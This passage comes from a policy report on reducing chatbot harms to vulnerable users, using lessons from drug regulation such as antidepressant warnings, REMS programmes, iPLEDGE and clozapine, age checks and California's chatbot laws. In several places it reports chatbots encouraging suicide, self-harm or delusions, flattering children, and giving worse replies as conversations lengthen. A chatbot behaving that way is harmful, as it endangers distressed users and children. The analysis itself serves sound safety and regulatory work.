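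Studies that follow individual patients avoid the problem with national trends. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Dawson and Pies, 2026) concludes that antidepressants protect adults overall and don't increase completed suicide in younger people. This is compatible with the FDA's trials, which found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour but no deaths. It doesn't show that young people died because they went without the drugs, since a drug that doesn't increase suicide may not prevent it either.

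The warning and the publicity around it very probably reduced treatment. They may well have increased suicides too, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### How a warning can do more harm than good

Suppose that a warning puts off a fraction d of patients and that doctors watch the rest more carefully. Let m be the number of suicidal crises that closer monitoring prevents per remaining patient, and g the number that treatment would have prevented, on balance, per patient put off. The warning does more harm than good when dg is greater than (1 − d)m, which happens when

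d > m/(m + g).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warning puts off 100 of 1,000 young patients. If g is 0.05, those 100 have five more crises in total. If monitoring prevents one crisis per 100 remaining patients, it prevents nine, and the warning helps. If it prevents only one per 500, it prevents fewer than two, and the warning hurts the group it was supposed to protect. The warning breaks even if it puts off about 17 per cent of patients in the first case and 4 per cent in the second.

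For antidepressants, m is largely unknown because so few researchers studied monitoring. g depends on who stops treatment. In 2004 the FDA had approved only one antidepressant, Prozac, for depression in children, and some of those who stopped may have been taking a drug that didn't help them. If the warning mainly discouraged such prescriptions, g could be negative, meaning that the fall in treatment was beneficial.

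A warning can fail even when every word is true. The antidepressant label put the drug's danger in a prominent box, and readers could easily overlook the danger of untreated depression. People can make matters worse by repeating a warning inaccurately. Dawson and Pies note that the US health secretary wrongly told Congress that the antidepressant warning covers homicidal behaviour.

Britain is making its antidepressant warnings more prominent. On 15 October 2026 its medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced that patient leaflets will carry a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and that a card will go in or on the medicine box. Pharmacies may stock the card before it reaches the packs (Marshall, 2026). From 2027 patients will also receive a leaflet on both benefits and risks at their first appointment about antidepressants. The MHRA says it doesn't want to discourage use and urges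 patients not to stop without talking to a professional. Presenting benefits and risks together, with a clinician present, seems a sensible response to the fall in treatment in America. Prescription figures will show whether it avoids another.

### The notices chatbots carry

Chatbot companies already use several kinds of notice. ChatGPT displays the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and OpenAI's health service has the disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment quoted earlier. In August 2025, OpenAI also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. The Uehiro Oxford Institute doubts that a line about mistakes is enough to counter people's deep tendency to treat a chatbot as a person.

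Some notices are now compulsory. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough that a general-purpose chatbot may count as one. Operators must:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
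- disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

The act also required break reminders every three hours for known minors, a duty that Adam's Law (2026) replaces with other protections for children. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That count will measure how often the notice appeared, but not whether anyone called the crisis line.

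Levi, McTigue and Slawe, in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, note that the act doesn't explain how to apply its "reasonable person" test, and advise companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI even if most users already know. Read literally, the test may not require a notice on ChatGPT, since few reasonable people mistake it for a human. The test is also poorly suited to the danger, because someone can agree that a chatbot isn't human and still believe it is a conscious machine with a message for them.

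An earlier draft, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required the notice for everyone at the start of each conversation and every three hours after that. New York has a similar rule, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). Maine doesn't specify when the notice must appear, and Utah requires disclosure before people use the chatbot or when they ask. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour every night wouldn't see a three-hour reminder, though they would see New York's notice at the start.

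### Do the notices work?

There is little experimental evidence. In *CompanionSim* (2026), a sample of Americans rated simulated chatbots that behaved in different ways. People liked a chatbot less and had less "cognitive trust" in it (confidence in its competence) when it gave a disclaimer or referred to itself as an AI. These behaviours had no significant effect on how human it seemed or on "affective trust" (the sense of an emotional bond). If that pattern holds in real use, a notice may make people more sceptical of a chatbot's advice without making them less attached to it.

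The same study found that frequent AI users gave higher ratings for both cognitive trust (β = 0.51) and affective trust (β = 0.45). This is an association, so people who trust chatbots may simply use them more. Either way, a notice has to overcome more trust among frequent users. The experiment measured opinions of simulated chatbots, so it can't show whether a notice changes how long people talk to a chatbot, whether they follow dangerous advice, or whether they contact a crisis line.

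Reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot could also harm them, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and her colleague Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They argue that people who knowingly seek out a chatbot don't need to be told what it is, and that a lonely person may find the reminder painful. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, they expect less harm when the conversation is less emotional, and want research on when and how to give reminders. Their concern rests on reasoning and individual cases, so it is a stronger reason to test reminders than to abandon them.

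### When nobody stands between the label and the user

A doctor who reads the antidepressant warning can ask about earlier suicide attempts, prescribe fewer tablets and arrange to see the patient again the following week. The pharmacist can also pass on the warning, and the doctor can reassure a patient who overreacts to the leaflet. A chatbot user has to interpret a warning and decide how to act on it alone.

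Intermediaries don't guarantee that a warning will work as intended, however. American doctors decided whether to write those prescriptions, and prescribing still fell. *Clinician compliance to recommendations regarding the risk of suicidality* notes that most guidelines recommend careful monitoring after treatment begins but differ on how long the risk lasts and which patients it affects. Busy clinicians have to work out what "close observation" on a label means in practice.

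Unlike a paper leaflet, a chatbot can display a warning when it becomes relevant. Someone who asks how to taper off a medicine could see advice about sudden withdrawal immediately, instead of needing to remember a notice from sign-up. These warnings depend on the same imperfect detection as other safeguards.

### A model label

A label for a general-purpose chatbot could contain these five statements, each of which has a different amount of evidence behind it.

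| Statement | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| "You are talking to software, not a person." | Certain, though it may not reduce attachment. |
| "No regulator has approved this chatbot to diagnose or treat illness." | Easy to check for each product. The company would have to change it after any approval. |
| "Its health advice is sometimes unsafe. Ask a doctor or pharmacist before starting, stopping or changing a medicine." | Good. The study of donated ChatGPT histories supports it, although an AI model did the rating. |
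| "If you have had psychosis or mania, it may reinforce beliefs that come from the illness. Plan how to use it with your doctor or someone you trust." | Moderate. Clinical records and simulated conversations support "may", but nobody knows how often it happens. |
| "If you are thinking about suicide, contact a crisis line or emergency services now." | Sound advice, but its effect on chatbot users is uncertain. |

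The label gives no percentages, because the rate of unsafe answers has changed from one model to the next. It also omits any claim that chatbots raise the risk of suicide, because current evidence is compatible with either a rise or a fall. Claiming that they relieve depression would also be premature, because trials of general-purpose products have found small and inconsistent effects. A warning about loneliness could be added if more trials confirm that people feel less lonely after giving up AI.

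A label saying "Do not use if you are depressed" would be the riskiest addition because it might drive away people who have no other support, repeating the antidepressant problem. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3 per cent of young adults using a companion chatbot said it had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts. Such reports can't prove the chatbot was responsible, but they are a reason to find out what depressed users would do without it before telling them to stop using it.

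The randomised rollout described earlier could also test the label, if the company asked users a month later what they had understood and whether they had sought help from a person. Suppose 20 per cent of distressed users seek such help without the label. By the standard formula, about 1,100 distressed users in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 25 per cent. The company should also ask whether people had stopped confiding in anyone, since the label might discourage them from talking about their distress instead of leading them to seek help.

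## Restricting access through a risk management plan

If labeling alone can't keep a drug's benefits above its risks, the FDA can require a risk management plan (REMS) that controls who prescribes, supplies and takes the drug, as it once did for clozapine. The agency can then approve drugs it would otherwise have to keep off the market. RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a guide for regulatory staff, quotes a description of these plans as replacing the "binary" decision of whether a drug is on or off the market with "more tiered, nuanced controls".

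### How a REMS is built

The FDA may require a REMS when it decides that a drug's benefits will not outweigh its risks without one. The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* lists what the agency must consider: the number of likely users, the seriousness of their disease, the expected benefit, the length of treatment, the seriousness and background rate of the possible harms, and whether the drug is a new molecule. The agency can also impose a REMS on a drug already on sale if it learns of new safety information.

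The plan can include a guide for patients, letters to doctors and, for drugs that people may abuse or take in overdose, packaging that limits the supply. The strictest measures are the "elements to assure safe use":

- training or certification for prescribers
- certification for pharmacies and others who dispense the drug
- supply only in certain settings, such as hospitals
- proof of safe conditions, such as a blood test result, before the patient gets the drug
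- monitoring of each patient
- enrolment of each patient in a registry.

The FDA can impose these elements only on an effective drug that it would otherwise refuse or withdraw, and they must be proportionate to a specific serious risk on the label. They must not be "unduly burdensome on patient access", and the agency must particularly consider people who have life-threatening diseases, difficulty getting healthcare or functional limitations. Within 30 days of imposing an element, it must publicly explain how the element will reduce the risk.

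The company must assess the plan by 18 months, by three years and in the seventh year, and report how far each of the plan's goals is being met. The FDA can order changes to improve safety or to reduce the burden. The law also bars companies from using the restrictions to block generic versions of their drugs. That rule is worth copying for chatbots, because a large company could favour safety requirements that only it can afford.

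In the European Union, a company must submit a risk management plan with almost every application for a new medicine, although most medicines need no controls beyond an ordinary label and prescription. The plan lists the known and possible risks and the gaps in the evidence, and describes how the company will study and reduce them. When Europe and the United States both restrict a drug, the European rules can be lighter. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) notes that European regulators have allowed yearly blood tests for clozapine patients after two years without neutropenia, while the American schedule remains monthly.

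### iPLEDGE and birth defects

Isotretinoin treats severe acne but can cause severe birth defects. An earlier safety programme called SMART had limited success, so the FDA asked the manufacturers for a stricter one, according to *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* The new programme, iPLEDGE, took effect in 2006 and required doctors, pharmacies, wholesalers and all patients, including men, to register in a single database. A patient who could become pregnant needed two negative pregnancy tests before starting and another every month. She and her doctor each entered the two forms of contraception she would use, and the entries had to match before she could get the drug.

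*The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* examined 9,912 courses of treatment among 8,344 patients in California. Under SMART, the earlier programme, 3.11 of every 1,000 courses exposed a fetus to the drug, compared with 2.67 under iPLEDGE. If iPLEDGE caused the whole difference, it prevented one exposure for about every 2,300 courses.

But there were only 29 exposures. The hazard ratio was 0.76, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.36 to 1.61, so the result is compatible with anything from a 64 per cent fall to a 61 per cent rise. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 230,000 courses under each programme to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a small fall. SMART had similar rules, with manual checks of the pregnancy tests, so the study estimated what the central database added and can't show what would have happened with no programme.

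National figures are no clearer. Harvard Gazette reports that pregnancies reported to the FDA peaked at 768 in 2006 and, after 2011, settled at between 218 and 310 a year. The drop could reflect fewer pregnancies, less reporting or fewer women taking the drug. ConsultantLive notes that prescriptions to women who could become pregnant fell after iPLEDGE began. According to an editorial summarised in NHS's *US Food and Drug Administration Reports of Pregnancy*, the data couldn't show whether iPLEDGE worked, but fetal exposure remained unacceptably common.

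In Canada, where the programme is voluntary, a study cited in *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* found between 3.1 and 6.2 pregnancies per 1,000 users, depending on the definition of pregnancy. The Californian study found about 3.5 per 1,000 patients across both American programmes. The methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but nothing in these figures suggests that compulsory registration made a large difference.

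One likely reason is that iPLEDGE can verify a pregnancy test but not contraception. A monthly test can stop treatment early in a pregnancy, but only after exposure has begun. Signed agreements may not help much either. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* describes a randomised trial of the agreement form in the REMS for the abortion drug mifepristone. Patients who took a knowledge test after reading and signing the form knew no more than those who took it beforehand.

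The burden of iPLEDGE was easier to see. In December 2021 the programme moved to a new computer system, and many patients, doctors and pharmacists couldn't log in. The FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* acknowledges that this disrupted treatment for many patients, and the manufacturers were still fixing the problems a month later. In February 2026 the agency approved lighter rules, which let doctors accept home pregnancy tests once treatment has started and remove a waiting period for patients who collect their first prescription late. It then postponed the changes from August to 15 November to allow more testing, according to the FDA's *Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November* (2026). OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reports that the agency has also ordered lighter rules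 for thalidomide and two related cancer drugs.

### Why the FDA ended the clozapine programme

Six months after clozapine went on sale in Finland in 1975, 17 patients had developed an extreme shortage of white blood cells and eight had died. The United States didn't approve the drug until 1989 and restricted its supply from the start. Patients needed a blood test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that.

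The FDA's review of the programme, *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), examined whether the risk had changed since 1989 and whether there was still a "care gap" between the care patients needed and the care they got. In a study of veterans, 0.4 per cent of patients had developed severe neutropenia within a year, compared with 1.3 per cent on the 1989 label. The FDA didn't conclude that the drug had become safer, because the veterans might not be typical, but it did find that doctors now knew much more about the danger.

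However, doctors were testing less often than the label recommended. In two studies, new patients had a median of 2.1 and 3.1 tests a month instead of four, and about 37 per cent had no test in the month before they started. There were still very few deaths or hospital admissions from neutropenia. Nobody could tell how much the REMS contributed to these low numbers, because the FDA had never fully enforced it for fear of interrupting treatment.

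The FDA first estimated that full enforcement could have delayed or prevented treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year. In a correction, FDA (2024) withdrew that estimate and instead reported that 64,208 patients had gained access to clozapine through exceptions to the rules. That figure doesn't measure how many would have gone without the drug under full enforcement.

About 148,000 Americans received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, or 12 to 18 per cent of those who might have needed it. In a survey of 196 doctors who had prescribed clozapine, nearly 60 per cent agreed that the programme's requirements had delayed treatment. But *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*, which appears to report the same survey, found that two-thirds thought the programme's good features outweighed the bad. The survey left out doctors who had never prescribed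 clozapine, and the paperwork may have put some of them off prescribing it.

Delay can be dangerous for these patients. In a trial of 956 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder and a high risk of suicide, 24 per cent of those on clozapine made a serious suicide attempt or needed hospital care to prevent one within two years, compared with 32 per cent of those on olanzapine, another antipsychotic. For every 1,000 such patients who took olanzapine because they couldn't get clozapine, about 80 more would have had one of these crises in that time. Clozapine would have caused roughly 4 to 13 cases of severe neutropenia per 1,000 patients in the first year, and most of those affected would have survived with monitoring.

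Psychiatric News (2024) reported that Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist on the advisory panel, wanted better ways to support monitoring without a "punitive and technocratic approach". The FDA expected access to improve once the programme ended. Preusch and colleagues found that new prescriptions rose from an average of 9.86 to 14.99 per 10,000 patients a month after the change, and the share of patients on clozapine rose from 6 to 7 per cent. The increase was gradual, with no jump when the rules changed.

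Those rates may exaggerate the improvement. The average number of new clozapine patients fell from 154 to 140 a month, because the number of patients in the calculation shrank by roughly 40 per cent. A change in which patients remained in the database could explain some of the increase in the rates. The study also didn't measure neutropenia. Ending the programme still looks reasonable, since nobody could show that the programme made patients safer, but it is too early to say how many patients have gained treatment as a result.

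### Applying the elements to chatbots

Each part of a REMS has a possible chatbot version, but some fit much better than others.

| REMS element | Chatbot version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Guide for patients | A short guide at sign-up, repeated when a risky subject comes up | Many users won't read it |
| Certified prescribers | A clinician approves use by patients in treatment | Most users have no clinician involved |
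| Certified pharmacies | Schools, app stores and companies that build on the model meet safety conditions | Users can go directly to a website |
| Certain settings only | A clinic offers a supervised therapy mode | Users can have a similar conversation at home |
| Proof of safe conditions | Users complete a questionnaire before a feature opens | Answers may be false, or out of date within days |
| Monitoring | Software looks for signs of a crisis | False alarms and loss of privacy |
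| Registry | Volunteers let researchers follow their health | Volunteers may differ from other users |

The biggest difficulty is that chatbots have no prescriber, whereas a REMS relies on doctors and pharmacists who can refuse to supply a drug and may lose their licences if they ignore the rules. Requiring a clinician's approval for every chatbot account would use up appointments that ill people need. Certification would suit schools better, because they already know who their pupils are and can keep safeguards switched on.

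Vulnerability is also harder to detect than a low blood count. Someone who wants to keep using a chatbot has a reason to hide a psychiatric history. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, note that some patients don't recognise their own symptoms, so even an honest answer can be wrong. If a company excludes someone, that person can often open another account within minutes.

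Excluded users could also switch to another product. iPLEDGE covers every version of isotretinoin, so a patient can't avoid it by changing brands, but one chatbot company's rules don't bind its competitors. Suppose a company excludes a group of vulnerable users. If a share s of them move to a product k times as dangerous and the rest stop using chatbots, the exclusion increases total harm when s × k is greater than 1.

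In the Singaporean chatbot comparison described earlier, Grok's rate of repeated harmful behaviour was about five times GPT-5.5's. If severe harm rises in the same proportion, which nobody has shown, k is about 5. Excluding vulnerable people from ChatGPT would then do more harm than good if more than a fifth of them moved to Grok.

Better screening would require more personal information. A company could ask for medical records, or track users' location, sleep and social contacts, but a leak could expose millions of psychiatric histories. Garcia and colleagues add that constant observation can itself distress someone with paranoia. People might also stop telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if they expected to lose access, which would make warning signs harder to find.

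### Restricting features instead of people

A company can avoid much of this screening by restricting the riskiest features, because it can do that without identifying vulnerable users. In an invented example, one feature provides 5 per cent of a chatbot's benefit and causes 40 per cent of its harm. Removing it would leave 95 per cent of the benefit and 60 per cent of the harm, raising the ratio of benefit to harm by more than half.

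Long sessions are a reasonable candidate for restriction, because the audit of nine models found that replies tended to get worse as conversations continued. But a strict time limit could cut someone off during a crisis, so the company would need to exempt those conversations.

It is harder to decide whether to restrict a chatbot's memory, because memory can help sustain a delusion but can also make health advice safer. The study of donated ChatGPT histories showed that safe advice often depends on what a user has revealed before. A company could let the chatbot remember an allergy or a recent operation, but not a user's belief that they are on a secret mission.

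Romantic role-play would be easier to remove without affecting ordinary tasks, though some adults value it. Users already attached to a character may be upset if it suddenly disappears, so a company could first stop offering the feature to new users. Researchers know little about how much harm each of these features causes, which is a good reason to test restrictions one at a time.

### Certification in stages

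Garcia and colleagues propose another way to limit access, for chatbots used in psychiatry. They worry that an answer suitable for most people can harm someone who interprets it unusually. For example, a user might write that a drug cartel is after them and ask what to do. Advice to call the police or go into hiding is sensible for someone in real danger, but it could strengthen a delusion in someone with paranoid schizophrenia.

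They would therefore certify a chatbot for a particular use by a particular group, in four phases:

1. Clinicians closely supervise a trial in a low-risk group, such as people with mild depression.
2. The developer extends the trial to people with related conditions and tests each new group separately.
3. The chatbot becomes more widely available, but only for the uses and groups already tested.
4. Monitoring continues, and a major update or evidence of harm can lead to a new review or the loss of certification.

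This phased approach would suit a purpose-built therapy chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot is already available to almost everyone for almost any use, so a regulator would have to withdraw existing uses to start at the first phase. It could more easily apply the phases to a new feature, such as a mode for long conversations about emotional problems. Frequent updates would still be a problem, because each might require another review.

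Garcia and colleagues consider the objection that so much caution could delay help for many people to protect a small group. They reply that about 23 per cent of Americans have some form of mental illness, though they accept that far fewer may interpret a chatbot's answers unusually. The size of the group can't settle the matter alone, because the harm from delay also depends on what help people have while they wait.

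### Adam's Law

The closest legal equivalent to a REMS for chatbots is California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. It passed the state's two chambers 39–0 and 64–4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and the governor signed it on 10 September 2026.

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that SB 1119 keeps the broad definition of a companion chatbot from California's earlier act, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too. Apart from a rule on establishing users' ages, most duties apply only to operators that allow users under 18. The table lists the main duties, taken from the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

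| Duty | What the operator must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Evaluate possible harms to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and reduce the risks it identifies | From 1 July 2027 |
| Child safety policy | Publish a description of its safeguards | From 1 July 2027 |
| Crisis protocol | Refer children to crisis services. If there is a credible and imminent threat, notify a linked parent or help the child reach a crisis line | From 1 July 2027 |
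| Protective defaults | Turn off lasting memory and push notifications, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings | From 1 July 2027 |
| Independent audit | Have an outside auditor check compliance, then repeat the audit every two years | By 1 January 2029, or before first release if later |

Operators can still give users aged 16 and 17 a limited form of memory if it has effective safeguards, and they don't have to notify a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering children excessively, expressing romantic interest in them or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over some violations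 that cause actual harm.

An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of the listed harms to a minor, according to the official summaries on CalMatters (2026). The final law doesn't include that duty. Its nearest provision requires operators to take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks they have identified. An operator could therefore take every reasonable measure and release a product that was still dangerous without breaking that provision. The family of an injured child might still win a product liability case, because Adam's Law leaves other legal duties in place.

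The definition of psychological harm is also poorly suited to protecting vulnerable users. It covers severe harm to "a reasonable child", which could exclude a reaction that only a child with a psychiatric illness would have. Physical harm has no such limit, so the law would still cover foreseeable self-harm by that child.

Unlike the rules for a REMS, the law doesn't require a regulator to approve the operator's plan, and it has no general rule against unduly burdening access. A two-hour limit may protect one teenager and interrupt another's homework, but the law doesn't require the operator to measure such interruptions. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need audits until 2032. That spares small companies the expense, but a companion app could have many teenage users and still fall below the revenue threshold.

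The audit rule could affect updates. After its first audit, an operator needs another before releasing a substantial modification if the risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. If a new OpenAI model did worse on self-harm tests, as GPT-5.6 did, and the assessment found the same problem for children, OpenAI would need an audit before releasing it.

### A model plan for a general-purpose chatbot

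This plan combines the more useful parts of a REMS with restrictions on features. A company or regulator could adjust the proposed numbers.

1. **Goal.** Within a year, halve the rate of replies that encourage suicide, self-harm or delusions in a published set of long test conversations. The share of distressed users who get help from another person must not fall.
2. **Basic access.** Adults can use the chatbot for ordinary tasks without psychiatric screening. Children get the protections in Adam's Law, wherever they live.
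3. **Restricted features.** Memory of emotional conversations and romantic role-play are off by default. Adults can turn on each one after reading a short explanation of its risks. The chatbot suggests a break after two hours, except during a crisis.
4. **Crisis response.** If software detects a possible crisis, a more careful model takes over, refers the user to a crisis service and continues the conversation. For adults, the company contacts only a person the user has chosen.
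5. **Settings chosen in advance.** Anyone who has had psychosis or mania can choose stricter settings while well. Loosening them takes 48 hours.
6. **Schools and other suppliers.** Schools and companies that offer the chatbot must keep its safeguards on and report serious incidents. The company cuts off those that don't.
7. **Privacy.** The company uses information about a user's mental state only for safety, and deletes it after 30 days unless the law requires longer storage.
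8. **Burden.** Every three months, the company publishes the number of false alarms and the share of legitimate requests that the chatbot refused. It also surveys users who left about where they went for help, and reports separately on people who can't easily see a clinician.
9. **Assessment.** The company introduces each restriction to randomly chosen users first and compares them with other users after three months. An outside auditor reports after six and 18 months, and before any update that lowers the safety scores.
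10. **Changes.** If a feature appears to cause severe harm, the company turns it off while it investigates. If a restriction has shown no benefit after 18 months, the company removes it, unless the auditor publishes a reason to keep it for a further fixed period.

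## Setting and enforcing age limits

Adam's Law adds protections for a calm 17-year-old but none for a 19-year-old having a psychotic episode. Any age limit has this weakness because it uses age as a stand-in for vulnerability. Lawmakers still use age because a birth date never changes and reveals much less about someone than a psychiatric history does.

### When age is a good enough marker

Age is a good marker when most of the harm falls on people below the limit and they gain little from the product. If minors suffer a share q of all severe harm, the age check catches a share c of minors, and the restriction removes a share e of the harm to those it catches, then the limit prevents a fraction qce of the total.

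Suppose, with invented numbers, that minors suffer 20 per cent of a chatbot's severe harm, an age check identifies 90 per cent of minors, and the age limit halves the harm to those identified. The limit would prevent 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 9 per cent of all severe harm. A perfect age check would raise that only to 10 per cent.

For suicide, q may be small, because fewer than one in 20 Americans who die by suicide are under 18. Psychotic illnesses most often begin between the late teens and the early thirties, so a limit of 18 would miss most of those cases too. Chatbots may affect teenagers more strongly than adults, which would raise q, but nobody has measured by how much. Risk also doesn't drop sharply at 18, and the FDA's antidepressant warning now covers patients up to 24.

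The better argument for treating children differently is that their consent to a risk counts for less than an informed adult's. This justifies giving minors extra protection even if their risk is no higher than an adult's, but it doesn't justify leaving adults in crisis unprotected.

### Children's cough and cold medicines

American parents could once buy cold medicines for babies without a prescription, although nobody had shown that the medicines worked in young children. In January 2007 the CDC reported that three infants, all six months old or younger, had died in 2005 with high levels of a decongestant in their blood. It also estimated that emergency departments had treated 1,519 children under two for problems linked to cough and cold medicines in 2004 and 2005.

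In October 2007 manufacturers announced that they would withdraw cough and cold medicines labelled for infants. A week later an FDA panel voted 13 to 9 against using such medicines in children aged two to five. In January 2008 the FDA advised parents not to give them to children under two. That October the manufacturers changed their labels to say "do not use" for children under four, two years below the limit the panel had supported.

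*Adverse Events From Cough and Cold Medications After a Market Withdrawal* (Shehab, Schaefer and colleagues, 2010) compared the 14 months before the withdrawal with the 14 months after it. Estimated emergency visits by children under two fell from 2,790 to 1,248. The total for children under 12 hardly changed, which implies more visits by older children, though the estimates come from a sample of hospitals. Hampton and colleagues (2013) later found that, after the label change, these medicines' share of emergency visits for drug reactions among two- and three-year-olds fell from 9.5 to 6.5 per cent.

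About two-thirds of the visits in the first study involved children who found and swallowed the medicine unsupervised. An age limit on a label can't stop a toddler from drinking an older sister's syrup, although having fewer bottles in the house will help.

Age was a very good marker for these medicines. Children lost almost nothing from the age limit because the medicines probably didn't work for them, and the buyer was a parent who knew the child's age. A teenager opens a chatbot without a parent, may well get useful help from it, and has a reason to lie about their age.

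### Five ways to establish a user's age

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The user types a birth date or ticks a box | A child can lie in seconds |
| Device or app-store signal | The operating system passes on an age bracket based on what someone entered at set-up | That person may have lied, and several people may share the device |
| Facial estimate | Software estimates age from a selfie | Errors of two or three years are normal |
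| Identity document | The user uploads a passport or driving licence, often with a matching selfie | Some people have no document, and a leak exposes those who do |
| Prediction from behaviour | Software looks at account data and patterns of use | It needs time to gather evidence, and its accuracy depends on what it can see |

Behavioural evidence of age varies in strength. *Part E* of the Australian Age Assurance Technology Trial lists electoral enrolment, school year, transaction history and email metadata among the possible signals. Being on the electoral roll is strong evidence that someone is an adult, unlike chatting late at night.

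Facial age estimates have the best published error rates. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested software for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, and NIST updated the results in August 2025. Several of the better systems misjudged the ages of 18- to 24-year-olds by an average of 2.2 to 2.6 years on photographs taken in immigration offices.

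A company can allow for such errors by setting the pass mark well above the legal age. With a pass mark of 25, one of the best systems let through only 1.9 per cent of 17-year-olds and 0.1 per cent of 14-year-olds. It also required about 14 per cent of adults to prove their age in another way. Young adults bore most of that burden, because the system passed just 3 per cent of 18-year-olds and 10 per cent of 20-year-olds.

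The choice of system matters just as much. At the same pass mark, the worst system let through 52 per cent of 17-year-olds. By May 2026 the lowest false-pass rate at a pass mark of 25 was 1.7 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

In comments to California's justice department, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, cited a much worse result from NIST's work, with false positive rates above 40 per cent for 17-year-olds. The difference probably comes from the pass mark, since software that is usually wrong by two years will mistake many 17-year-olds for 18-year-olds.

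In Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, six providers' systems tried to admit only people aged 16 or over, without a margin. They let through 73 per cent of 15-year-olds and 38 per cent of 13-year-olds, according to the trial's *Part D*. They also refused some 16-year-olds, but the report gives the share as 8.5 per cent in its text and 13.9 per cent in its table. These results exclude two other providers that did consistently badly.

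Errors are also more common for some groups than others. One system in the NIST tests passed 27 per cent of 17-year-old males born in West Africa but 3 per cent of those born in Eastern Europe. The gap was much smaller in the best systems. The Age Assurance Technology Trial found that some products were less accurate for non-Caucasian users and for women and girls near the age limit, and that bad lighting made errors more common. NIST didn't test disguises or make-up, which a 15-year-old might try.

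### What the errors mean for 100 million users

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, including 10 million minors. Its age check catches 90 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million minors | 9 million | 1 million |
| 90 million adults | 4.5 million | 85.5 million |

The check flags 9 million minors and misses 1 million. It also restricts 4.5 million adults, who make up a third of the 13.5 million people flagged.

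If fewer users are minors, a larger share of the people restricted are adults. With 2 million minors and 98 million adults, the same check would flag 1.8 million minors and 4.9 million adults, so 73 per cent of those restricted would be adults.

A second check can lift restrictions on wrongly flagged adults, but it also gives minors another chance to pass as adults. In the first example, suppose 90 per cent of the wrongly flagged adults prove their age and 10 per cent of the flagged minors succeed with a borrowed document or an older friend's face. Only 450,000 adults remain restricted, but the number of minors treated as adults rises from 1 million to 1.9 million.

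A company could instead ask everyone for a selfie and use the NIST system to pass only those who appear to be 25 or older. Even if all 10 million minors were 17, the system would let through about 190,000 of them, but about 12.6 million adults would need a further check. The number of adults would probably be higher, because NIST gave every age from 18 to 71 equal weight and chatbot users are likely to be younger on average.

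### California's two attempts

In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms. These included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, offering therapy without professional supervision, having sexual conversations, and putting the user's approval ahead of accuracy or safety.

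Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He supported its aim but thought its broad restrictions might keep minors off these products entirely. He also argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely, which they can't do if the law bars them from using it. He signed California's first companion chatbot act the same day.

Newsom's worry about a total ban was reasonable. Even the best chatbots in the Singaporean comparison sometimes behaved harmfully in a crisis, so no company could easily say that its product was incapable of doing so. Supporters could reply that toymakers have to fix a toy that sometimes injures children before selling it to them. But children can usually get a similar toy when one fails this test, whereas every general-purpose chatbot might have failed at once.

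Under the text on GovBuddy, Adam's Law instead requires an operator either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the main protections for children. An operator that chooses the second option can't relax the default limits on memory, notifications and time for any user until it actually knows that the user is an adult. Eichen and Leong note that many other states' laws protect minors only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, their age. Those laws give companies an incentive not to ask users how old they are.

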